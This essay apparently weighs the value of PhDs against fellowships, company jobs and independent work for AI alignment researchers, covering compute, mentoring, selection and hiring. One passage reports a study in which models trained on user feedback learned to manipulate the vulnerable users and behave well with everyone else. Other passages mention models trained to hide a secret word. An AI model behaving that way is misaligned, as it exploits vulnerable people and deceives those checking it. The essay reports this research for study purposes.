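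A more recent example is LatentQA, which Alexander Pan released with two colleagues in 2024 while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. It lets a researcher ask questions about a model's activations in plain English. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, Pan and his colleagues gave a model prompts that set up a trait, such as a persona, and saved its activations. They had a commercial model write questions and answers about each trait, then trained another model to answer the questions from the activations.

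In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built directly on this, training on about a million examples that were more varied. They tested their system on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, and it matched or beat every rival method on three of four tests. Four of the eleven authors worked at Anthropic, and *Activation Oracles* presents the approach as an alternative to the company's main line of interpretability research.

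Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that these systems still make things up and give vague answers. Their improvements made the systems noticeably nicer to use but only marginally more capable. Anthropic has meanwhile developed a related technique, which trains one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates the technique with cases from the company's pre-release safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

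It is also hard to credit the PhD itself for the follow-up work. Karvonen's affiliations were MATS and a non-profit, and Bauer and De Schamphelaere each listed MATS alongside a university. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) was a collaboration between a MATS researcher and a Berkeley doctoral student. They trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate people to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behave well with everyone else. A student could have done most of this work in a fellowship, and v measures how the PhD compares with that option.

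### How much universities contribute overall

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) counted papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six leading American universities produced 795, and five AI companies produced 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities did. Across all research on generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

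Part of the gap may come from companies publishing selectively. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic with only about 60 papers each, after dividing shared papers among their authors. But selective publishing can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind published 969 papers and still averaged 72 citations. Citations also measure attention more than usefulness, and the data don't separate students from professors.

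Nobody seems to have measured how often companies adopt academic safety work. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon says it funds academic alignment research and borrows from what universities present at conferences, but it has obvious reasons to say so. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by company and university researchers, though they note that researchers constantly move between the two. Some ideas probably reach companies the way Burns's did, when the person who had them takes a job there.

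### Computing power

The largest models train on many thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, while a student has a handful. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Some waited two or three days for their turn on a shared machine. The sample was small and recruited by word of mouth, but an earlier, larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found similar limits. In it, 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, and students had the fewest.

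These figures are old by AI standards, but Allen and Taufer (2026) still quote the four-GPU result in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* They add that new money is mostly going to departments that were already rich. Between 2024 and 2025, research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom barely changed. A student's computing power therefore depends a lot on which offer they accept.

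Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what students can do with these resources. With careful optimisation, four A100s (a common university GPU) can train a model with one billion parameters from scratch in 18 days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. Training a large model from scratch is therefore out of the question for nearly all students, but adapting or studying one that already exists is much cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues needed only 10 hours on one H100, a newer GPU, to train their system for an eight-billion-parameter model. Khandelwal's timings suggest that an H100 is roughly twice as fast as an A100, so the typical academic could do the same in about five hours. (The whole project would have taken far longer, because most runs in a research project are experiments that don't make it into the final version.)

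Two larger studies suggest that GPUs matter less than students fear. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those using more computing power received more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences and also found a positive link, but GPUs explained little of the difference in citations.

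Both studies cover only published papers, so they miss the projects that students never started. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German PhD in AI safety, describes regularly dropping ideas because they seemed to need too much computing power, but calls this only a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, and someone with a bigger budget can then scale it up if they like it. Limited computing power hinders interpretability, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), benchmarks and theory least.

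Public computing resources help too, though not everyone gets to use them. Allen and Taufer report that NAIRR, a national pilot programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. On older national systems, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users.

### The inside of the strongest models

Companies don't usually let outsiders see the activations or weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of their best systems. Even professional evaluators rarely get to see a model's internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and companies decide case by case what to share. They have a real security reason to limit access, since someone who can see activations and gradients can reverse-engineer parts of a model and sometimes recover its weights (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous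 Capability Evaluations*, 2026). But the same paper argues that access to the internals can uncover dangerous behaviour that testers miss when they only see a model's answers.

A student can instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download, though the results may not carry over to closed models. In one encouraging case, Karvonen and colleagues developed their method on three open-weight models and got similar gains from more varied training data on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. But they needed Anthropic staff to run that check, and Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models. Students can also train an open-weight model to hide something and then try to find it, as in the secret-word experiments, but they can't easily tell whether a secret planted on purpose looks like one that a more capable model develops by itself.

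Companies also run access schemes for researchers, which are more useful for testing a model's behaviour than for studying its internals. Lavinda (2026) examined ten schemes in *After the Award*, including three from Anthropic that provide credits and seats, and two from OpenAI. Six of the ten provide credits for models or cloud computing, two provide subscription seats, one provides computing time and one provides a mixture. Six of the ten have no stated access period.

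Lavinda also describes her own award, a 25-seat workspace that she planned to share with supervised students. Her university requires a review of AI tools, even free ones. She filed a request, received an automated ticket, and had no substantive reply 18 days later. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but a student with a conference deadline would have had to find another way to do the work.

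### The supervisor's grant and the supervisor's taste

Students paid from a professor's grant often can't choose their topic. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds that even a student with other funding is unlikely to pursue an idea the supervisor hates.

Allen and Taufer argue that when universities make funding a condition of promotion, academics reasonably work on whatever funders will pay for. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A professor who has just lost a grant has less room to let a student try something unusual. Allen and Taufer raise this as a concern that needs investigating but don't measure how often students lose a good topic because of it.

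Gleave and colleagues think students have much more freedom. With a hands-off adviser, they say, a student can work on almost any topic, and three to five years is long enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas. It also helps if the student has their own funding. In his paper, Turner thanks the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund for supporting him. Both exist largely to reduce extreme risks. The National Science Foundation supported his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli. Turner might have written the same paper on a departmental stipend, but he didn't have to persuade a panel of computer scientists that power-seeking was worth studying.

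The problem mostly disappears if the supervisor already works on alignment. A grant that commits the student to the professor's alignment project may even raise v in the first two years, when the student doesn't yet have good ideas of their own.

### Courses and peer review

Coursework lowers v mostly at the start, and mostly in the US. Gleave and colleagues also think it's fine for new students to take on projects unrelated to safety, which may be good training but produces no alignment research.

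The early years of a PhD count for more on a short timeline, because transformative AI is less likely to have arrived by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's work is worth 0.2 times as much as the alternative for the first year and a half of a five-year PhD, and 0.8 times as much after that. The plain average is 0.62. If the median arrival date is 2.5 years away, weighting each year by the chance that transformative AI hasn't yet arrived lowers v to about 0.53. A British student with little coursework, or an American who arrives with research experience, loses less value to a slow start.

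Peer review is slow, but it delays other researchers less than one might expect. Pan and colleagues released LatentQA in 2024, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) cites it as a 2026 conference paper. Karvonen and colleagues were able to build on it in 2025 because AI researchers post their papers online before review and read each other's drafts.

The student still loses time to peer review. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* compares it to a random number generator and describes the frustration of repeated rejections for bad reasons. Each rejection can mean weeks of rewriting to satisfy a reviewer who wanted one more experiment, instead of starting the next project. A fellow who wants a conference paper faces the same reviewers, so this lost time lowers v mainly when the alternative is a job that doesn't require publishing.

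### Publishable, useful, and far from the product

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that academics often judge an idea first by whether it would make a popular paper, so trendy subjects get crowded. Gleave and colleagues agree that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact, except in departments where other people care about alignment. They don't expect a PhD to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, and recommend learning that from safety workshops, internships or time at a research hub.

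The wider field's norms may suit alignment research poorly too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should reverse mainstream priorities by designing for the worst case and inviting rival teams to attack their results. But a student who spends six months trying and failing to break someone else's safety method probably won't get a paper out of it, even though the result is useful.

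Published safety research is narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 34.9% were about interpretability and 93.8% relied on automated measurements. Only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a deployed system. A student who wants to study how AI systems fail in real use will find few examples to follow.

Companies aren't obviously better, though. In Strauss and colleagues' data, about 6% of academic papers on generative AI and 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Universities produced 53 papers on misinformation, and companies produced eight. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage companies from publicising harms from their own products. A student may therefore have an advantage in studying topics that companies prefer not to discuss.

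The strongest reason to prefer a company is that its staff know better what to work on. They hear about a new safety problem as soon as it appears, and can put a solution straight into the product. Companies also have records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail, which outsiders rarely see. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics choose problems that don't matter in practice. It makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects a company to adopt straight away. This is one former student's impression, but companies' lead in citations is consistent with it.

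Students can partly make up for working outside AI companies. Williams and Carroll simulated users to study a danger of training on user feedback, so they didn't need any company's data. Internships let students see how companies work and sometimes use their computers, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the National Science Foundation, though students can't always publish the results. Living near other safety researchers also helps, which is a reason to prefer a PhD in London or the San Francisco Bay Area to an equally good one far from any AI industry.

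### Which projects have a high v

The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured v directly. They assume the student is past the first year and would otherwise have a good job or fellowship in AI safety.

| Kind of project | v | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Near 1 | Needs little computing power or access, and few employers pay for it |
| Interpretability on open-weight models | Near 1 | The student can see everything inside the model, and four GPUs are often enough |
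| Benchmarks and red-teaming of public models | Fairly high | Company credits cover much of the cost, but the models change quickly |
| New training methods, tested on small models | About a half | The student can show that an idea works, but somebody else has to test it at scale |
| Safety of the strongest models during training, or of systems in use | Near 0 | The student can't see the models or the usage records |
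| A supervisor's project unrelated to safety | Near 0 | It may be good training, but it isn't alignment research |

With a five-year median timeline, the break-even multiplier is 1.1 for a project with a v of 0.9 and 1.9 for one with a v of 0.1.

A student's v depends as much on what she would otherwise be doing as on her project. An interpretability student with a good supervisor might have a v of 0.5 if she turned down an interpretability job at Anthropic, where she could have studied unreleased models with a large team. Her v might be well above 1 if she would otherwise have been an independent researcher with one rented GPU and nobody to read her drafts.

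## Does a PhD train researchers better than a fellowship, a lab job or independent work?

A PhD grant pays for training as well as publications, and most people who defend the degree care more about the training. The break-even formula counts that training in m, the relative value of a year's work after the PhD. Nobody seems to have measured m, and the people who argue about it mostly draw on their own careers.

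### How a PhD is supposed to produce a research lead

Gleave and colleagues say AI safety is short of people who can develop a new research agenda, judge which ideas are worth pursuing and teach others to do the same. These skills are hard to practise on their own, because someone who only has ideas rarely gets far in a technical field. A future research lead therefore has to work on a variety of projects and see which ones succeed. Good engineers can test more ideas in the same time, but they still have to learn from the results.

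Mentors matter so much in this account because testing an idea can easily take six months. Someone working alone finds out whether their ideas are any good about twice a year, or ten times in five years. An experienced researcher can often see straight away that an idea leads nowhere and explain why, so a student who takes a proposal to a weekly meeting gets 40 or 50 judgements a year. Gleave advises students to learn to predict what as many good researchers as possible would say about an idea, including post-docs and senior students as well as the supervisor. By the time students disagree with their supervisor and can say why, they are well on the way to being leads.

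A PhD provides three to five years of funded supervision. The supervisor has a reason to help, since universities judge professors partly by how well their students do. Professors in top departments have ten or more years of research experience, and Gleave considers them comparable to senior team leads at the big AI companies. Publishing forces students to explain their work to people outside the alignment community, which helps if they later want other machine learning researchers to take safety seriously.

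He finds the alternatives weaker on these points. Managers at companies often set the agenda, so an engineer gets little practice at choosing problems. Alignment non-profits often have a set agenda too, and many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors. Most independent researchers have no mentor. He accepts most criticisms of PhDs but still thinks the other options are usually worse.

The claim covers only people who want to lead research, and Gleave says most roles in AI safety don't need a PhD. He tells aspiring engineers to join a great team because they will learn to build and run experiments faster there. He also acknowledges that the field may already have enough research agendas, in which case it mostly needs people to carry them out.

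His account of learning also explains why he doesn't expect a PhD to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. Students get better at predicting whatever their mentors comment on, and most professors comment on whether an experiment will work and whether reviewers will like the paper. A student whose supervisor cares about alignment also gets practice at judging importance. Other students have to get that practice elsewhere, such as in a fellowship with a safety researcher.

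### Slow feedback, stressed supervisors and bad habits

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls PhDs poor learning environments because feedback is slow and infrequent. A project takes months or years, and the student learns whether it succeeded long after finishing, when a conference accepts the paper or somebody uses the result. The student may see the supervisor once a week, and a supervisor with many students working on different things may not know the student's topic well. Company and non-profit staff typically check in with a manager more often and have a team to learn from.

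Gleave and his critic contradict each other less than it seems, because Gleave counts a mentor's opinion of a proposal as feedback, while his critic mostly counts publication and adoption. They agree that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* even lists research taste, the ability to generate and judge ideas, as a good reason to do one, because students can have ideas, watch them fail and have better ones. They wouldn't learn that from a boss who told them what to work on. So whether a PhD trains researchers better depends on how many supervisors mentor well.

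One commenter on Gleave's essay, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimates that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. Even Gleave's ideal of regular conversations about ideas would take up very little of the week, though, since half an hour in a 40-hour week is only 1.25%. The commenter's claim that most supervisors are too stressed to spend much time training anyone is more worrying. The commenter had seen bad mentoring do tremendous damage to students, and wouldn't recommend graduate school in any subject to someone who doesn't know how their supervisor treats people.

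Another commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach people to do research badly. The commenter said students in these programs learn poor methods of inference, write to sound clever instead of to explain, and become possessive about ideas, and that some have an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter accepted that good PhDs exist, but thought almost any other job would prepare someone better for research than a PhD under a supervisor who isn't honest and clear.

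Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, and recommended reading a supervisor's papers closely and asking their students hard questions before accepting an offer. He disagreed that a mediocre supervisor ruins the degree. A PhD drills students in basic habits such as including a baseline, running an experiment with several random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He said people in AI safety without a PhD or close mentoring often leave these out. Students also learn from classes, post-docs, other students and reviewers, and most of the people he had seen work under a flawed supervisor became fine researchers.

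Someone could easily check Gleave's point about habits by recording whether a few hundred alignment papers have baselines, repeated runs and confidence intervals, then comparing the results for first authors with and without doctoral training. Nobody seems to have done this. His point about flawed supervisors is harder to test, and he says the admissions process might deserve much of the credit.

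### Mental health

Both sides agree that many PhD students are unhappy. Gleave calls graduate students' mental health "notoriously bad" and says many get limited support. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes the same problem from experience and says studies support this account. Neither gives a figure, so they don't show how large the problem is.

A survey of PhD students alone wouldn't show whether other routes are better, because the alternatives may be bad too. Gleave's impression is that independent researchers, and staff at some alignment non-profits, might be doing as badly as PhD students, and that people in more structured jobs are often doing better. He thinks many complaints about PhDs are about open-ended research, where feedback is scarce and most ideas fail. If so, anyone training to be a research lead will face the same problems on any route.

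That defence doesn't cover low pay or dependence on one powerful person, which have little to do with how hard research is. One commenter listed reasons people avoid PhDs, starting with depression and pay, and added that PhD students very commonly tell others not to do one. Gleave replied that he had enjoyed his own PhD, where he had interesting colleagues, an adviser who wanted good research more than publications, and almost complete control of his time. He suggests that anyone unsure try research in a university first, through a thesis or a short job as an assistant, and talk to students in the departments they might join.

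Mental health also affects how well a PhD trains researchers, since a student who spends two years depressed learns less and may leave research. Both Gleave and his critics advise people who think they are at high risk to seriously consider something other than a PhD.

### Will companies train more alignment researchers than universities?

Some of Gleave's readers cared more about which route can train enough people than about which trains one person best. One said academia will be the only system for producing high-quality researchers at scale over the next few years, and called MATS impressive but tiny. Another offered to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and guessed that the company-trained researchers would perform well.

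One reader asked whether companies that train researchers are retraining people who already have master's degrees and doctorates, or hiring new graduates and teaching them research from the beginning. The reader knew a little about Google and DeepMind through friends, and didn't think the companies' internal incentives suited teaching beginners. Others replied that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people with only an undergraduate degree, and that these people get at least some research mentorship.

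The bet on companies to train researchers looks good so far in terms of numbers. Anthropic's fellowship alone has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and MATS, which isn't a company but draws many of its mentors from companies, is no longer tiny. But the number of people who have been through a programme is weak evidence of how many can lead research. If a company hires a physicist with a doctorate and teaches her about language models in three months, it has in one sense trained an alignment researcher, but she got most of her research training at a university.

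The supporter of universities also worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry. If academics keep leaving, companies will end up training more people, whether or not they do it better than universities.

### What short fellowships offer

According to MATS's latest figures, in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in the programme since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The main programme lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, though *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* advertised a ten-week version. Fellows can then apply for another 6–12 months of funded research, and MATS accepts over 80% of them. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager who helps to scope the project and clear obstacles.

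One of Gleave's commenters put mentors' time at about 30 minutes a week, which equals the minimum Gleave recommends, an hour every other week. At this rate, a fellow gets six hours with the mentor over 12 weeks, or about 32 hours with a full year's extension. A PhD student gets about 120 hours over five years, assuming 48 weeks a year. The PhD's advantage is therefore mostly that the mentoring lasts longer.

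Comparing a PhD with a fellowship alone is a little unfair to fellowships, because fellows keep learning afterwards. A fellow who joins a good safety team has a manager and colleagues to learn from for the next four years. For someone choosing in 2026, the alternative to a PhD is a fellowship plus whatever job it leads to, and the job supplies most of the training.

Gleave thinks mentors' time is scarce, but a commenter disagreed, pointing to the number of researchers who volunteer for MATS. The commenter seems to be right about short commitments. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars for the winter 2024–25 programme, nearly three times the 80 that MATS expected to accept. But some of those mentors may not have been very good, and half an hour a week for three months is a much smaller commitment than supervising somebody for five years. The commenter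 guessed that many mentors would happily continue afterwards, and wished MATS would count how often they do.

Anthropic runs the other large programme, which lasts four months and doesn't require a PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning. Over 65% of its 200-plus fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the first cohort had 10 to 15 people and lasted six months, and that more than 80% of them produced papers. The programme is now shorter and has many more people, which could easily lower the share who publish, and some recent fellows may still be writing.

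Fellows have some choice of problem, but less than a PhD student with a relaxed supervisor. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. At MATS, fellows apply to particular mentors. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 61% of the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026 got one of their three favourite mentors or groups. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) treats the projects that four fellowships offer as a guide to what senior researchers are working on. Working on mentors' ideas suits newcomers who don't yet have good ones of their own, but it gives them less practice at rejecting bad ideas.

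Some fellows have still become leads quickly. While at MATS, Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped to organise two conferences on the subject and now runs Timaeus, a research organisation built around it, which is close to what Gleave means by developing a new agenda. Joseph Bloom, whose profile lists a double degree in computational biology and statistics, joined MATS's fifth cohort and now heads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts. MATS chose these three for its front page out of 631 people, so their careers show that the route can work, but not how often it does.

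The employment figures also need some care. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or doing independent alignment research, but only 46% of alumni had answered. The true share could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also lists alumni working on AI capabilities, including one who described their job as being on Anthropic's pretraining team. MATS's front page gives no response rate for its more recent figure of 75%. The 80% figure it has used elsewhere covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to a MATS mailing-list announcement.

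### Learning on the job

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees. 80,000 Hours also interviewed two machine learning engineers who had very successful careers without a PhD, but success as an engineer doesn't show that someone can set a research agenda.

One commenter on Gleave's essay, who had no undergraduate degree, published papers without much research mentorship and then joined OpenAI. They spent a substantial amount of time there exploring their own research directions, with advice from a manager and many other colleagues. They called their case quite unusual and warned others against generalising from it. Still, the case shows that at least one company sometimes gives junior staff the freedom Gleave thinks they usually lack.

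Employers differ a lot, though. The commenter who bet on companies thought five years as a research engineer trains research skills at least as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better, but had a vague sense that research engineers learned less at DeepMind, where research scientists and research engineers had quite different jobs, than at OpenAI or Anthropic. An applicant should probably ask how many people on the team have moved from carrying out projects to proposing them, and how long it took. If the company can't name anyone, it is a poor place to train as a lead, even if its engineering is good.

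Anthropic now treats judgement about research as the scarce skill, as Gleave did in 2024. When it announced a new residency in November 2026, it wrote that, as models improve, the researchers who can set an agenda and pick the problems worth working on become more and more important. The residency lasts six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000–500,000 a year. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning.

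This supports Gleave's claim about what is scarce but slightly weakens his claim about where it comes from. Anthropic evidently believes that someone can learn to choose problems while working in physics or at a start-up, then apply the skill to alignment after a few months of study. Professors have PhDs, but founders and senior engineers often don't. The residency has not yet shown that the skill transfers this easily, and it takes people whose careers are much longer than five years, so it's weak evidence about what a 23-year-old should do.

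### Working independently

The evidence on independent research is worse than that on the other three routes. No organisation admits people to it, so nobody keeps a list of those who started, and there is little record of those who gave up after six months. The people we hear about are mostly those who published something or got hired.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* favors most alternatives to the degree but calls independent research a very risky path on which most people struggle. 80,000 Hours says many people find it tough to learn independently because they have much less structure and mentorship. Gleave compares independent researchers to entrepreneurs, who tend to be unusually self-motivated but are still strongly advised to find a co-founder. He thinks working alone may be only a modest disadvantage in areas like mechanistic interpretability (working out what individual parts of a model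 do), where experiments give quick answers. In areas where each test takes months, a researcher without a mentor can waste a year on an idea that someone more experienced would have dismissed.

For a good number of MATS scholars, the fellowship replaced independent work. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what scholars said they might have done that winter without MATS, with several answers allowed. The most common answer among those reported was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, and 13% mentioned independent research with one.

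Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, estimated in a testimonial for MATS that he learned alignment more than three times as fast there as he would have on his own. He had been teaching himself a branch of mathematics because he liked it, without a view of which parts of alignment mattered. His estimate is one person's guess, and MATS chose to publish it, but it fits Gleave's argument about why mentors help.

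The 2024 alumni survey is of limited use for judging persistence, because the 78% it reports as still in the field includes people "conducting alignment research independently" as well as people in alignment jobs. Someone on a secure contract at a safety non-profit and someone living on the last month of a grant would both be counted.

### The routes side by side

| | PhD | Short fellowship | Job at a company or non-profit | Independent research |
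|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About five years | 10–12 weeks at MATS, often with 6–12 months more; four months at Anthropic | Open-ended | As long as the money lasts |
| Mentoring | Perhaps one meeting a week, for years | Perhaps half an hour a week, plus a research manager at MATS | Manager and team; usually more frequent than in a PhD | Whatever the researcher can arrange |
| Choice of problem | Wide with a hands-off supervisor, narrow on a project grant | A choice among mentors' projects | Mostly the employer's agenda | Complete |
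| Selection | About one offer for every eight applications in North American computing | About one place for every 18 applicants at MATS | Competitive, with no overall figure | Only by whoever provides the money |
| What people did next | 61% of new American computing PhDs with a known job went to industry | 75% of MATS alumni are in the field; over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company | Some people without doctorates lead teams | No systematic record |

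People quote the bottom row in arguments, but its figures are the least comparable. The PhD figure covers all computing PhD graduates, most of whom never intended to work on alignment, while MATS's 75% covers people who chose an alignment programme. The fact that 75% of MATS alumni work in the field also doesn't show that MATS caused any of them to do so.

### Why the outcomes don't show which route teaches more

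Every route selects people who were already promising. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS fellowship, according to an unsigned web analysis of selection data from MATS (2026). The site warns of several problems in its data, so these numbers deserve some caution. MATS also selects for research taste. About 394 of the roughly 600 finalists on the empirical track took a test of it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Some fellows who leave with good taste therefore already had it when they arrived. PhD admissions work in much the same way, but use publications and references instead of the test.

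MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers by alumni of each cohort. In the sixth, 31 of the 33 people who stayed for what appears to be the extension programme had published at least one paper (94%), compared with 26 of the 42 who left after the main programme (62%). These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from extra training, because the people with the most promising projects had the most reason to stay, and the extension itself gave them time to write. Comparing cohorts is also misleading because recent ones have had less time to publish, and only 12 of the 87 people in the ninth had published after about six months.

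Selection can also make PhD training look worse than it is. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests the degree as a reasonable alternative for people who have tried and failed to get jobs at safety organisations, and good-but-not-top programmes are often easier to get into. If many alignment students start a PhD for that reason, they may do worse afterwards than employees of the same age, even if the PhD trained them better.

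The vast majority of research leads have a PhD, partly because of who got hired, so this is weaker evidence for the training than it sounds. Commenters on Gleave's essay recalled that DeepMind used to require a doctorate for research scientists, though not for engineers, and thought it had been relaxing the rule. If a company lets only its research scientists propose projects and hires only PhDs for that role, all of its leads will have PhDs, even if the degree taught them little.

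A funder also needs to know what share of people who do PhDs become research leads, which can't be worked out from the share of leads who have PhDs alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the field's 100 leads have doctorates. If those 80 came from 1,000 people who did PhDs in relevant subjects, and the other 20 came from 200 people who went straight into jobs, then 8% of the PhD group and 10% of the other group became leads. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that leading a new agenda isn't the most common path for PhD graduates.

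Many people can't be assigned to one route because they have taken more than one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, did a PhD in machine learning, some independent research and a MATS fellowship. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a PhD at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. MATS lists both among its alumni, and their universities could fairly do the same.

A route can also help a career without teaching much. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. According to the survey's commentary, respondents named skill less often than connections and credentials. Skill is first in the accompanying table, but the other three benefits total 75 mentions. Getting a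 good researcher noticed helps the field, but it isn't training, and a doctorate from a famous university also gets researchers noticed, though more slowly.

### What would settle it

No published study seems to compare PhDs rigorously with fellowships, lab jobs or independent work. The ideal test would take people who were equally likely to do a PhD or something else, assign them to a route at random, and see who was leading good research several years later, but nobody seems to have run anything like it.

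The closest evidence is MATS's analysis of its own fellows, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which tried to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from their applications, including their level of education. Across three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The analysis summarises this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so a higher degree evidently didn't reliably lead to better ratings.

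The MATS result is weak evidence against PhDs. Each regression had between 55 and 67 people, and mentors rated the fellows during a three-month project, which may not reveal who can develop an agenda over five years. MATS had also already chosen these fellows from a much larger pool. A fellow without a PhD probably got in because something else about them was impressive, and a fellow with a PhD may have needed fewer other strengths. The two groups could therefore perform equally well even if a PhD teaches a great deal.

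If reviewers can't reliably predict who will do well, the people they narrowly reject should be similar to the people they narrowly accept, so comparing the two groups later would give a reasonable estimate of what the programme added. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on its waiting list. It could contact everyone in both groups in 2029. One cohort would reveal only large effects, since a difference between 75% and 60% would be barely distinguishable from chance with groups of this size. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a few years of data would be much more informative.

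The Mellon Mays fellowship encourages American undergraduates from under-represented minorities to pursue PhDs, and its fellows complete them at high rates. Because the programme selects its fellows, those rates alone don't show how much it helped them. In *An Evaluation of The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's Effect on PhD Production*, Prenovitz, Cohen and colleagues (2015) set out to estimate the programme's effect while taking this selection into account. Alignment funders mostly still quote similar raw figures without adjusting for selection.

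To compare a PhD with the alternatives, a funder would need to follow people who could have done either. It could ask every applicant which offers they hold, then track those who had both a PhD place and a job or fellowship, including the ones it didn't fund. The people who chose the PhD would still have different reasons from those who didn't, but the two groups would be much more alike than a random PhD student and a random engineer. The funder should record whether they propose and lead research that other people build on, since counting publications favours the PhD and counting jobs at safety organisations favours the alternatives.

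A quicker method would directly test Gleave's central claim that PhD students learn to predict which projects will work. Someone could write up 50 real project proposals whose results aren't yet public, ask first-year and fourth-year PhD students, fellows, company engineers and independent researchers to predict the outcomes, and repeat the exercise with the same people two years later. Comparing how much each person improved would control for most of the differences they started with. The test wouldn't measure how well people judge whether a result matters for safety.

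## What does the field lose if it trains few PhDs?

Even if fellowships and jobs trained researchers as well as PhDs do, the field would still need people with doctorates for any important job that requires one. Recent job adverts suggest that hardly any such jobs exist outside universities.

### What employers ask for

None of eight adverts for alignment and safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind required a PhD. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* came close, asking for a PhD or equivalent research experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post, described a PhD or master's as "nice to have but not required", but asked for four years' experience in a field such as red-teaming and a strong research record. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job that involved checking the written reasoning of AI systems for signs of misbehaviour,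 mentioned no degree. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and listed formal credentials among the things candidates did not need.

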